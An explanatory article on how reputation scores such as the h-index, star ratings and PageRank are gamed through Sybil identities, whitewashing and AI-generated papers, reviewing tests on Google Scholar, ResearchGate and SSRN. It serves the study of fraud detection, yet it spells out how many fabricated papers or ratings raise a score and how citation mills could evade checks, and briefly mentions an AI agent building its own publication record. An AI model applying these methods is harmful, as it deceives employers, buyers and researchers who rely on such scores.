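# Gaming of automated reputation scores by AI-generated identities and content

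## How reputation scores work and how fake identities defeat them

A reputation score is a number or rank that a system computes from recorded behaviour or opinions and shows as a guide to whom or what to trust. Online shops show average star ratings for products and sellers. Discussion sites order posts by votes, academic databases count citations to a researcher's papers, and search engines rank web pages partly by the links to them. People use such scores mostly to judge strangers they know little else about. Some platforms have begun to score AI agents too. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, posting or writing code, with little human direction.

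Reputation scores are based on records, and people can create those records without doing what the records are supposed to reflect. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reputation. Trust is one party's belief that another will act as expected, trustworthiness is the quality that makes the other party deserve that belief, and reputation is the collective view of that quality, formed from public information such as ratings and reviews. An attacker who invents a hundred satisfied customers improves a seller's reputation without making the seller more trustworthy. Inventing them convincingly used to take a lot of writing, but generative models can now produce plausible text with almost no effort. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that this weakens every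 signal that depends only on content existing.

### Counts, averages and graphs

The simplest scores are counts. A site adds up votes, downloads, accepted code contributions or citations and publishes the total. eBay's feedback forum, for example, summed the positive and negative ratings that buyers and sellers gave one another. A plain count gives every item the same weight, so a hundred votes from one person add as much as a hundred votes from a hundred people, unless the site can tell that they came from the same person.

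The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 for comparing researchers. It is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose only paper has 1,000 citations therefore has an h-index of 1. The index takes surprisingly little effort to inflate, although it looks harder to inflate than a raw citation total because a single famous paper can raise it by at most 1.

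Suppose an author has ten papers that nobody has cited. Someone then writes ten fabricated papers that each cite all ten. Every older paper now has ten citations, so their author has an h-index of at least 10. The older papers can be fabricated too, in which case twenty documents are enough to give that score to an author who has never done any research. More generally, h fabricated papers that each cite all of an author's h papers give that author an h-index of h. Fifty fabricated papers with fifty references each, an ordinary length for a reference list, are therefore enough for an index of 50. An author with some genuine citations needs fewer. If the ten papers start with six citations each, four fabricated papers are enough to reach an index of 10. This works only if the database indexes the fabricated papers. If the database discards self-citations, the citing papers need other authors'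 names, which can be invented.

A star rating is an average, so the effect of false ratings depends on how many ratings already exist. If a product has n ratings with an average of a stars, then k false five-star ratings move the average to (na + 5k)/(n + k). Reaching a target average t therefore takes k = n(t − a)/(5 − t) false ratings. A product with 10 ratings that average 3.8 needs 14 false ratings to reach 4.5, while a product with 1,000 such ratings needs 1,400. New products and new sellers are therefore easy to promote with false ratings, and easy for a rival to damage with one-star ratings.

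An average doesn't show how much evidence it rests on, so some designs report that separately. In subjective logic, a scheme that Prost adopts, a record of r positive and s negative reports yields a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which sum to 1. The uncertainty is 1 for a newcomer with no reports, 0.2 after 8 reports and 0.02 after 98. This helps a reader tell a newcomer from someone with a long, mixed record, but one attacker with 98 accounts lowers the uncertainty exactly as much as 98 real customers would.

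Graph methods try to do better by giving endorsements unequal weight. They treat participants as the nodes of a network and each endorsement as a link from one node to another, and a link counts for more when it comes from a node that itself stands high. The best-known is PageRank, the algorithm on which Google built its search engine. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, explain it through an imaginary web surfer who follows links at random for ever. At each step there is a small probability α, typically 0.15, that the surfer abandons the trail and jumps to a page picked at random. The PageRank of a page is the share of time that the surfer spends there. For a web of N pages,

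PR(v) = α/N + (1 − α) × Σ PR(u)/d(u),

where the sum runs over every page u that links to v, and d(u) is the number of links on page u.

EigenTrust (2003) applies the idea to file-sharing networks. Each computer in the network rates the others based on its past dealings with them and scales these ratings so that they add up to 1. The algorithm then weights each computer's ratings by that computer's overall score and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. It also gives extra weight to a set of computers that the designers trust in advance, to guard against malicious groups whose members rate one another highly.

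PageRank has no such list. The α/N term in its formula gives every page, even a new one, a small score that it can pass on to other pages through its links. Anyone who can create pages can therefore create endorsements.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities so that a system counts it as many independent parties. These identities are called Sybils. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with one another directly. According to Prost's summary, Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent the attack except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

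Fake identities are hard to detect because a computer at the far end of a network receives only messages. It can require each identity to prove that it has something scarce, such as computing power or storage, on the theory that one machine posing as fifty cannot pass fifty tests. But an attacker with five times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass for five participants, and unless all the tests run at once, one machine can take them in turn. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists tests of computing ability, storage, bandwidth and internet addresses that researchers kept proposing after Douceur's result. Their stated aim was to discourage the attack, since they could no longer hope to prevent it. Requiring addresses from different parts of the internet, for example, does not stop an attacker who controls a network of hijacked computers.

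A platform with a central operator is better placed to resist Sybil attacks but is still open to them. *Distributed Computing Column 43* gives Amazon's product ratings as an example. To stop the attacks effectively, the operator would have to tie each account to a real person by checking private information such as credit card numbers.

A single Sybil can greatly increase a page's PageRank. Hopcroft and Sheldon use the fact that a page's PageRank equals 1 divided by the average number of steps the surfer takes to return to it. The owner of page v can shorten that trip by creating one extra page, linking v only to the extra page, and linking the extra page only back to v. A surfer who reaches v then returns in two steps unless a random jump comes first. If the chance of a jump at each step, α, is 0.15, the chance of a jump within two steps is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28. For an ordinary page,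 the chance that the surfer jumps before returning is close to 1. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that the average return time is proportional to this chance, so v's return time falls to about 28 per cent of its old value and its PageRank rises to about 3.6 times its old value, even though nobody else has added a link to v.

### Whitewashing and the cost to newcomers

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, whereas a Sybil attacker uses many identities at once. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats both as basic threats to reputation systems, alongside poor or dishonest feedback. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang) traces whitewashing to the ease of getting new names, since any scheme of reward and punishment is vulnerable when users can escape their punishments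 this way.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) is the classic analysis of how people escape a bad reputation by changing names. It describes a woman who told false stories of illness and abuse in an online support group for eating disorders. When the members found her out, she moved to another group, and then another. eBay tried to limit the problem by keeping feedback attached to users who changed their names, but a user could register again with a new email address.

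Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players pair off at random, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free, and the others cannot tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

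With permanent names, full cooperation is stable. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone in good standing, and they punish anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, this no longer works, because a player can defect, collect 2 points, rename and be treated as a cooperative newcomer again. A harsher convention, under which a single defection makes everybody defect forever, is stable in theory. In practice, one malicious player or one mistaken keypress would end cooperation for everyone.

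Under a sturdier convention, called paying dues, established players may treat newcomers badly, and newcomers put up with it for a while. Cheating a cooperative partner then gains one point (2 instead of 1), but a cheat who renames and next meets an established player loses two (−1 instead of 1). As long as players expect to stay for many rounds, keeping a good name is worth more than cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that once there is a small, persistent chance of malice or error, no equilibrium yields substantially more cooperation than this one. Where players can change names freely, newcomers, including honest ones, therefore have to accept worse treatment.

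Designers have some choice about what burden to place on newcomers. Prost describes Sporas, an early system that starts every newcomer at the lowest possible reputation, so that a new identity is never better than an old one. An entry fee lets people trust newcomers at once, but keeps out those who would gain too little to justify paying. A long registration process avoids the fee but wastes everyone's time. Friedman and Resnick proposed free identifiers that each person can obtain only once in a given community. These were a forerunner of the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person.

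An AI agent's empty record is therefore hard to interpret. The agent may be new, or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) may have retired a badly rated agent the day before and registered the same software under another name.

### Why no symmetric formula is Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. This rules out a very large class of formulas as fixes for the weaknesses of PageRank and the h-index.

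A reputation function takes a network of endorsements and returns a score for every node. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the usual definition of a symmetric function as one whose scores stay the same when the nodes are relabeled, so only the pattern of links matters. Vote totals and citation counts are symmetric, and so is PageRank when its surfer may jump to any page with equal probability. A score that starts from a list of trusted nodes is not symmetric, because exchanging a trusted node for an untrusted one changes the result. Symmetry is appealing because no participant starts with a privilege.

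A function is Sybil-proof if nobody can climb the ranking by adding Sybils. More exactly, if node A ranks above the attacker's node M before the attack, A must still rank above M and all of the attacker's Sybils afterwards. The attacker may create any number of nodes and arrange the links among them, but cannot forge a link from an honest node.

The proof works by copying the network. Take four accounts, A, B, C and M, where B, C and M all endorse A and nobody endorses M. Suppose the function ranks A first, as any reasonable one would. The owner of M now creates four Sybils, A′, B′, C′ and M′, with the same links, so that B′, C′ and M′ all endorse A′. The network now has two identical halves with no links between them, and swapping every account's label with its copy's leaves it unchanged. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, so it must give A and A′ the same score.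 The owner of M, which ranked below A, now has an account with the same score as A.

The argument applies to any symmetric function and a network of any size. An attacker can copy a community of thousands, including its most respected member, and a symmetric function will rank the forged member level with the original. The only exceptions are functions that never rank anyone above anyone else, which are useless as guides. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version in which the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one extra node.

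The theorem's practical importance depends on two of its conditions. First, as Hopcroft and Sheldon note, it forbids any improvement in rank, however small. They argue for limiting the damage from Sybils instead. Second, it assumes that Sybils take no money or effort to create. Copying four accounts is trivial, but copying the citation network of a whole discipline would mean fabricating every paper in it. A symmetric formula cannot provide protection by itself, so a symmetric score that holds up does so because identities and endorsements are difficult or expensive to obtain.

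The alternative is to give up symmetry. Hopcroft and Sheldon define a page's reputation as the probability that the surfer reaches it before the first random jump, which the page's own outgoing links cannot change. Sybils can then help their owner only by being places where the surfer might start. If the surfer may start anywhere, an attacker with enough Sybils can push a target's reputation to almost 1 − α, or 0.85, and everyone else's towards zero. If the surfer always starts from a fixed set of trusted pages, the Sybils contribute nothing. Ratings that limit how much endorsement can flow out from trusted nodes can also fall outside the theorem. All these designs require somebody to choose whom to trust at the start, and an honest newcomer with no connection to those chosen has no standing. Asymmetry also doesn't settle the question for every kind of system. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues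 (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, studied networks whose members do work for one another, and proposed stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

### What an attack costs

Since formulas alone give so little protection, the useful measure of a score is its attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move it to a chosen level. Part of that cost is the price of fake identities, or Sybils. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) models this price as a function of how many identities the attacker creates and, in some settings, how many everyone else creates, because attackers who buy from the same seller may affect each other's prices. Attackers have other costs too, and generative AI affects the various costs very differently.

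| Cost | What the attacker has to obtain | Effect of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Papers, reviews, posts or messages that pass for genuine | Falls to almost nothing |
| Persona | A name, biography, picture and consistent manner for each identity | Falls to almost nothing |
| Account | Whatever a platform demands at registration, such as a phone number or an internet address | Labour falls; phone numbers and addresses cost the same |
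| Payment | Purchases, fees and deposits | None |
| Elapsed time | Months or years of account history | None on the wait itself; tending the account takes less labour |
| Real interaction | Dealings with an honest party who agrees to take part | None on the need for consent; the attacker's share of the work may get cheaper |

Scores differ in which of these things an attacker needs. Inflating an h-index in a database that indexes anything resembling a paper takes little beyond text and personas, both of which are now much easier to produce. Voting on a discussion site takes hardly any text, so the main obstacle was always getting the account, and easier writing helps the attacker mainly by making the account look active.

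Creating accounts can cost money, but attackers can easily spread the expense over many accounts. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* explains that a domain name and an internet address cost money, but web spammers could create a great many subdomains under one domain. Free blog hosts removed even that expense. Platforms can also require new users to complete a time-consuming computation or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. CAPTCHAs are much less effective now that AI models can read images. Fees remain a deterrent, but Traupman cautions that a fee high enough to stop an attacker may also discourage legitimate users.

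Many systems use payment as proof of interaction, meaning evidence that a rater dealt with the party rated. How well this deters fake ratings depends on who receives the money. An attacker who buys from an honest seller spends the price of the goods, but one who controls both the buyer and the seller gets that money back and loses only the platform's commission and any transaction fees.

Designers can use waiting time as a defense in more than one way, since no model can shorten it. Prost suggests limits based on how fast people read. At about 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes nearly half an hour, so an assessment that arrives five minutes after the assessor first opened the paper cannot come from a full reading. Software can get around such a limit by waiting, and it can do so under a hundred names at once. Prost accepts that limits on each identity work only if identities are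 hard to obtain. An attacker in a hurry can avoid the wait for an account to age by buying an old one from its owner.

Real interaction is the hardest requirement for an attacker to avoid, because it needs the cooperation of someone the attacker does not control. *MeritRank* (2022), a design for decentralised networks, assumes that an attacker can freely create unlimited Sybils and unlimited links among them, but that any link between a Sybil and an honest participant must come from a real transaction. It therefore measures an attack by the reputation the attacker had to earn through honest work. AI can make that work take less effort where it consists of something models do well, such as writing code. The resulting record is in a sense true, since the work exists and somebody accepted it, but it covers only past conduct. Prost lists building up a good reputation in order to exploit it later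 as a separate attack. An agent whose principal plans to do this will have the same history as an honest agent until the exploitation begins.

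## Tests with invented authors on Google Scholar and ResearchGate

Google Scholar is a free search engine for academic literature that also calculates citation counts and h-indexes for researchers with a profile. Its software crawls the web and adds documents that look like academic papers, without an editor deciding which journals or websites to include. It covers ResearchGate, a social network where academics upload their own papers. Several researchers have tested how Google Scholar handles fabricated papers by inventing authors and checking what scores those authors received.

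Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive tests and reported them in 2024 in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review). *Scientific Reports* published the study in February 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*. A citation mill is a service or network that produces papers to add citations to chosen authors.

In May 2023, the team emailed over 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities to find out whether they relied on Google Scholar's citation counts. Most of the 574 who replied said that they consider citations when they evaluate candidates for jobs or promotion. Of those, over 60 per cent took the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2 per cent of those emailed replied, and academics with strong views on citation counts may have been more likely to do so. The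 survey is therefore better evidence of Google Scholar's lead over other databases than of how many academics consider citations.

### Five suspicious profiles

Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by starting from two of their own and following co-author lists ten steps outward. They looked for authors with at least 200 citations and ten publications whose yearly citations had jumped tenfold in a single year, with the jump making up at least a quarter of their total. This left 1,016 people. A paper that cited one of them rarely cited more than three of their works. The team kept the 114 authors who had 18 or more works cited by a single paper, and picked out the five who got the largest share of their citations from such papers, not counting papers they had written themselves.

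The researchers matched each of the five suspicious authors with an ordinary author of similar career length, output and citation count in a related field. They then looked up both groups' citations in Scopus, an Elsevier database that covers only journals approved by a selection board. For the suspicious authors, an average of 96 per cent of the citations from their best year were missing from Scopus, compared with 43 per cent for the matched authors.

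Ten papers that cited one suspicious author all listed the same 45 works. The team examined ten citing papers for each of the five suspicious authors, and 18 of these 50 papers listed the suspicious author's work in the bibliography but never cited it in the text. One two-page paper cited a single source in its text and listed 29 works by the suspicious author at the end.

The team chose these five because they were the most extreme cases it could find, so the gap between 96 and 43 per cent doesn't describe suspicious authors in general. The five cases still show that such profiles can stay on Google Scholar without Google suspending them.

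### An invented academic and fifty purchased citations

The team next invented an academic at a made-up university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under that name. The articles cited only one another, so that no real person's score would rise. The team tried to post them on four sites. They could not register the academic on arXiv, a large preprint server, because it requires new users to have an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. Two other preprint servers, Authorea and OSF, accepted the articles after two days of moderation, and ResearchGate accepted them at once. Authorea deleted the account and its articles two weeks later.

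Google Scholar credited the invented academic with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked the profile 36th in the world for research on "Fake News". Twenty papers that each cite the other nineteen would produce exactly these figures, since 20 × 19 = 380 and every paper would have 19 citations. The actual citation pattern must have differed slightly, because some of the articles also cited papers that the team had never written. Google Scholar listed those papers too and counted the citations to them. It also kept counting citations from the articles that Authorea had deleted.

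A reader who finds an h-index of 19 on such a profile therefore can't tell whether the citing papers still exist, whether the cited papers ever existed, or whether the author is a person. In Project Rachel, for example, the author was an AI agent that built up its own publication record.

While tracing the citations of one suspicious author, the researchers found a business that sold citations. Posing as the invented academic, they paid $300 for 50 citations. The seller also offered 100 for $500. The citations arrived in five papers, the first four after 33 days and the last after 40. The first four discussed the politics of fake news but appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry.

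The papers also cited blocks of works by other people. One author received the same 18 citations from all five papers, so the seller was probably filling several orders with each paper and spreading the cost of producing it. The researchers then checked everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors who had received blocks of at least ten citations from more than one paper.

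Bought citations raise an h-index more slowly than they raise a citation total. A paper adds at most one citation to any given work, so k extra papers can raise an h-index by at most k. If an author's index is H after the k papers appear, at least H works have H or more citations. Each of those works had at least H − k citations before, so the index was already at least H − k. The five papers could therefore raise a customer's h-index by at most five, at a cost of $60 or more per point.

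The seller said that 14 of the 22 journals it used were in Scopus. If so, bought citations, unlike articles uploaded to ResearchGate, can get into a database with a selection board.

### The c²-index

Ibrahim and colleagues propose the citation concentration index, or c²-index, to spot authors who receive many citations from individual papers. An author's c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite at least n of the author's works.

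Suppose six papers cite an author, and their bibliographies contain 9, 7, 4, 4, 2 and 1 of the author's works. Four of the papers cite at least four works each, but fewer than five cite at least five, so the c²-index is 4. Those four papers supply 24 of the author's 27 citations, or 89 per cent, a share the researchers call the c²-percentage. Multiplying the c²-index by the c²-percentage gives an adjusted index of about 3.6 (4 × 0.89).

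The adjustment keeps famous scientists' scores low. Other researchers often cite many of a Nobel laureate's works in a single paper, and some laureates have a c²-index above 40. But such papers supply only a small part of a laureate's citations, and no laureate had an adjusted index above 2. The team calculated these figures from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of over 200 million papers that Microsoft retired at the end of 2021. It also checked four scientists known from public scandals over citations or publishing, and all four had an adjusted index above 5. In the whole database, 485 scientists scored 5 or more. The team did not establish how many of them had done anything wrong, so these results don't show how often innocent scientists score that high.

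The adjusted index is much better at detecting bought citations when the buyer has no real record than when the buyer is padding one. An established author with 500 genuine citations, each from a different paper, might buy 50 more in five papers that each cite ten of the author's works. The c²-index is then 5, but only 9 per cent of the author's citations come from those five papers, so the adjusted index is about 0.45, which does not look suspicious. A newcomer who makes the same purchase and has no other citations gets an adjusted index of 5.

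An attacker can also spread the citations across more papers. An h-index of 20 requires at least 400 citations. Twenty fabricated papers that each cite the same 20 works are enough, but they produce a c²-index of 20. If each paper cites only two of the works, the c²-index falls to 2 and the attacker needs 200 papers. Writing the extra 180 papers would once have been a serious obstacle, but AI models have made it easy. The attacker still has to get them all into the database.

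Google Scholar also makes the index hard to calculate. It shows which papers cite a given work but not the full list of works that a paper cites, so an outsider has to collect every paper that cites an author and count the references. Some of those papers may be gone. Of the articles citing the five suspicious authors, 32 per cent were no longer on the servers that had hosted them.

The index could wrongly flag the pioneer of a small speciality whose few colleagues routinely cite all of the pioneer's work. It could also wrongly flag people who receive fabricated citations they never asked for. Researchers who gained citations from a network of fake preprints denied any part in it, according to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*. Grischa Liebel, one of the computer scientists who uncovered that network, pointed out that somebody could automate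 fake citations to a colleague. If institutions began to punish a high c²-index, a rival could raise someone's index as cheaply as a customer can raise their own. A high value is a good reason to read the citing papers, but it can't show who arranged the citations.

### A cat, one upload and a weekly record

Even nonsense papers can raise an author's citation count. In June 2024, Reese Richardson, who studies scientific fraud at Northwestern University, and the research-misconduct investigator Nick Wise saw an advertisement for citations. Many of the papers that cited the seller's customers were generated by Mathgen, an old program that produces mathematical gibberish. Richardson (2024) explains in *Engineering the world’s highest cited cat, Larry* that the two then used the same program to write 12 papers in the name of a family cat, and 12 more that cited all of them. They put the papers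 on ResearchGate. About two weeks later, Google Scholar credited the cat with 132 citations and an h-index of 11. Richardson estimated that the manual work took about an hour.

Google Scholar had this weakness long before ChatGPT. Richardson (2025) recalls in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that in about 2010 an invented scientist named Ike Antkare became one of the most highly cited authors on record. Google Scholar's software already counted gibberish papers, so generative AI has made little difference to whether it counts a fabricated one. It does make a difference to human readers, because anyone who opened one of the cat's papers could see that it was nonsense, while a fluent article on fake news might get past a moderator or a busy hiring committee.

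Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, tested ResearchGate with a single AI-written paper. They had been receiving alerts about cybersecurity papers that were thin, nearly identical and mostly by authors they could not trace. They had ChatGPT write a paper on digital forensics, put invented names on it and cited at least three of the suspect papers. Two notices in the document stated that AI had generated it for an experiment. ResearchGate published it anyway, and within 24 hours the citation counts of the suspect papers had gone up. The AI-written paper was still online when Al-Sinani and Mitchell wrote up their results.

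The upload shows that ResearchGate would host such a paper. The evidence that it raised citation counts is weaker. Al-Sinani and Mitchell do not report how large the rise was, and they had no control, such as a set of similar papers that theirs did not cite. The suspect papers belonged to a group that kept citing the same people, so another upload could have added citations on the same day. Al-Sinani and Mitchell acknowledge that they could not rule out outside influences, and that following one paper for a short time provides little evidence about other subjects or platforms. They conclude that the h-index can be manipulated in the same way, which is very likely true, but they observed only a rise in citation counts.

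A more recent test has the baseline that this one lacks. Kay Smarsly, an engineer at Hamburg University of Technology, recorded his own Google Scholar figures weekly while another researcher posted two papers online. The papers, drafted with help from ChatGPT, cited 50 and 75 of Smarsly's works. Smarsly (2026) reports in *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* that his total rose from 2,555 to 2,615 when Google Scholar indexed the first paper in June 2025, and from 2,629 to 2,715 when it indexed the second in July. The two papers account for 125 of those 146 new citations.

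Smarsly's h-index stayed at 27. Two papers could have raised it by two at most, and only if enough of his works had been just short of the citations needed. The invented academic's h-index rose from 0 to 19 with 20 papers because each paper cited works that had started with no citations. An established researcher needs many more papers to raise an h-index than to raise a citation count.

Unlike the other papers, Smarsly's two list a real author and had been presented at a workshop. Smarsly maintains that they meet academic standards and that there were scholarly reasons to cite him so often, though he also describes the heavy citation as a deliberate feature of the test. A moderator looking for invented names or nonsense would not have found any in these papers.

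### How common manipulation is

A single invented academic with an h-index of 19 proves that Google Scholar accepts fabricated records and uses them to calculate the h-index. Such tests cannot show how many real profiles contain fabricated records.

The true rate of manipulation on Google Scholar is unknown. The 114 anomalous authors are about 7 in every 100,000 of the profiles that Ibrahim and colleagues collected, but this isn't an estimate of that rate, because the team did not sample profiles at random and its filters ignored anyone who had added citations gradually or had fewer than 200. Some of the 114 may also be innocent. Looser definitions of manipulation give much higher figures. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to about 16 per cent of the authors in one set of medical papers may have manipulated reference lists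 to some degree.

Citations are for sale, and the going rate seems to be a few dollars each. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The calculating cat*, the advertisement that led to the cat's profile displayed the results of 18 apparent customers, who had each bought between 50 and 500 citations at $10 per citation. Ibrahim and colleagues paid $6 per citation in 2023, and in April 2025 Richardson found another seller offering 100 citations for $300. Three prices from different sellers are too few to show whether the rate is falling.

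### What Google, ResearchGate and others have done

Google removed the cat's papers and citations within a week of the profile appearing. It did not remove the fake papers that cited the seller's customers, which Richardson had described in the same article. In May 2025 Richardson reported that those citations were still in place. Google can therefore delete fabricated papers, at least when they attract publicity, but there is little sign that it looks for them.

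ResearchGate deleted the cat's profile by August 1, 2024. Its chief executive, Ijad Madisch, told the magazine *Science* that the company had not known that citation mills delete papers once Google Scholar has counted them. He said it would review its processes. ResearchGate nevertheless accepted the paper by Al-Sinani and Mitchell the following year.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy papers, acted faster. The seller Richardson found in April 2025 was using two fake journals, which reached Google Scholar because PhilPapers listed them. Together they had about 385 different articles, including one dated 2015 that discussed ChatGPT. Within days of Richardson's post, PhilPapers told him it had removed everything from both journals.

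Google Scholar was still counting unreviewed papers in the summer of 2025, as Smarsly's figures show. That December, Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) described a postdoctoral researcher who uploaded ten short documents to a preprint server within two days. In five of them, the researcher was an author of all 37 works in the bibliography. The researcher's Google Scholar h-index was 19 in September 2025, but only 9 when an investigator excluded self-citations and sources with little or no peer review. The profile disappeared on the day the reporters first got in touch, but the documents were still on the server a year after another researcher complained about them. Google did not respond to the reporters' questions.

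Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar's citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025) reported a different fault in the same month. Google Scholar often credits people with the work of others who share their surname. One scholar topped the table for educational leadership because of more than 80,000 citations to a research guide that he had only translated. He said he had not known about the errors, and he corrected his profile. Because of such errors, an implausible profile is not by itself evidence of an attack. Google also gave no comment for this article.

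Al-Sinani and Mitchell want Google Scholar to stop counting citations from unfiltered preprints, and want ResearchGate to verify every listed author through an institutional email address or ORCID, a registry of researcher identifiers. The first change would have blocked the citations to the invented academic and the cat, but not the 50 purchased citations, most of which came from a journal. The second would make personas harder to create, though probably not by much, since Richardson easily got the cat a university email address.

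Ibrahim and colleagues would rather keep the citations and let users filter them, for example by whether the source is peer-reviewed. Such filters need careful design because fields publish in different ways. The calculation that cut the postdoctoral researcher's h-index to 9 excluded conference papers as well as preprints, although conferences are among the main places where computer scientists publish.

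## Networks of invented authors found on ResearchGate and SSRN

Several researchers have discovered networks of invented authors by accident, after noticing something odd in their own citation records. One of the researchers behind the ResearchGate study by Erdoğan and colleagues found their own name on a Google Scholar article they had not written. The topic fitted the researcher's field, but the text was mostly nonsense, and the other listed authors did not exist at their supposed universities.

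Through a web search, the team found a ResearchGate account under the name of someone who had hundreds of papers in several fields but no trace anywhere else. Four similar accounts shared papers with it. The team suspects that all five belong to citation mills. It collected data on 2,988 papers that the accounts had uploaded.

Only about 1,000 of these papers seem to have been used to raise customers' citation counts. The others seem to have made the accounts look established. Many of those dated before 2022 appear to be genuine papers with long author lists, which the accounts probably re-uploaded to claim a share of the credit. From 2022 the accounts added several papers a month, mostly with co-authors the team could not trace. The file names often differed only by a running number. Al-Sinani and Mitchell noticed the same numbering in the suspect cybersecurity papers they examined, which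 typically listed an untraceable first author and a second author with an active ResearchGate profile.

### Identical reference lists

Researchers who write independently almost never cite exactly the same set of works, even on a narrow subject. Erdoğan and colleagues therefore grouped papers with identical reference lists and discarded any paper whose list matched no other.

Suppose six papers by different authors cite works a to f. Ada wrote a, b and c, and Dan wrote d.

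| Paper | Works cited | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | X |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | X |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | X |
| 4 | a, b, e | Y |
| 5 | a, b, e | Y |
| 6 | a, c, f | none |

The next step is to count the citations each researcher gets from the groups. Ada gets nine from group X (three papers that each cite three of her works) and four from group Y, or 13 in total. Dan gets three. The last step is to compare these figures with each researcher's total citations. If Ada has 20, 65 per cent of them come from the groups. If Dan has 300, the groups account for 1 per cent, and the seller may have included his paper only to make the list look more natural.

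In the real data, the team found 240 groups. It published figures for five authors who got between 45 and 81 per cent of their ResearchGate citations from these groups. The author with the highest share had only 27 citations, 22 of them from the groups. The most cited of the five had 436, including 224 from the groups. The team also found more suspicious papers citing this author outside its sample. Most authors the groups cited appeared in only a few groups.

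### How reliable the signal is

To see how often equal lists occur in ordinary research, Erdoğan and colleagues ran the same search on a citation network of almost 35,000 high-energy physics papers. They found 309 groups, more than on ResearchGate, but the physics network is over ten times as large. It has about 0.9 groups per 100 papers, compared with 8 on ResearchGate. Most of the physics groups also involve few citing papers or few cited works.

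Even the figure of 0.9 is probably too high, because the physics data omit citations to papers outside the network. If two papers cite the same two works inside the network and eight different works outside it, their reference lists look identical. The ResearchGate data are also incomplete. The team's software captured only about a quarter of the references, so some of the 240 groups may contain papers whose full lists differ. Incomplete lists alone probably can't explain the larger groups, since the physics lists were incomplete too and produced far fewer of them. A better comparison would apply the same software to ordinary ResearchGate papers from the same fields and years.

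Sellers could easily avoid exact matches between reference lists. If a citation mill has 30 works to promote and each fabricated paper cites 20 of them, there are about 30 million possible selections. A program choosing at random could produce 1,000 papers with less than a 2 per cent chance that any two lists matched. Each paper would still deliver 20 citations, so varying the lists would require no extra papers, whereas keeping a customer's c²-index low does.

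A test for heavy overlap would still catch this mill, because any two of its lists would share at least ten works. But it would also flag honest research groups that publish a series of papers on one project, and the mill could reduce the overlap by adding genuine references on each paper's topic. Large groups of identical lists are therefore good evidence of copying or coordination, but their absence is little evidence against either. The five accounts probably used identical lists because nobody was checking.

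### Reworded papers on SSRN

Another network based its papers on real research. Elle O'Brien, who works on data science at the University of Michigan, was looking through new citations of her work when she found a paper on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier. It appeared to be a reworded version of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. None of the SSRN paper's six authors existed, but three were listed with the same affiliations as O'Brien, Liebel and Baltes.

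According to Retraction Watch, the three then found that the fake paper cited many works unrelated to its subject. Liebel looked into a 2025 conference submission with 91 citations, one of the most cited works of the researcher who gained most from the fake paper. Four of the citations came from papers published by the two main computing societies, and nearly all the rest came from preprint servers. Liebel could not find the work in any of the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it, so the total may also have included indexing errors.

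Fifteen fake papers on SSRN cited the conference submission. Liebel quickly found the originals by searching for unusual terms that an AI model would be unlikely to change. SSRN had removed 11 of the fakes for plagiarism before Retraction Watch asked about them, and removed the other four afterward.

Rewording a real paper gives a mill a coherent study that can get past a moderator and makes ordinary plagiarism checks less effective. However, someone may recognise the original. If an AI model had invented the studies as well as the authors, Liebel would have had no originals to find, and SSRN would have needed a different reason to remove the papers. A search for identical reference lists might have missed this network. O'Brien's alert suggests that the copy of her paper kept some of the original references, and if the other copies did the same, their lists would all differ.

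### Who arranged the citations

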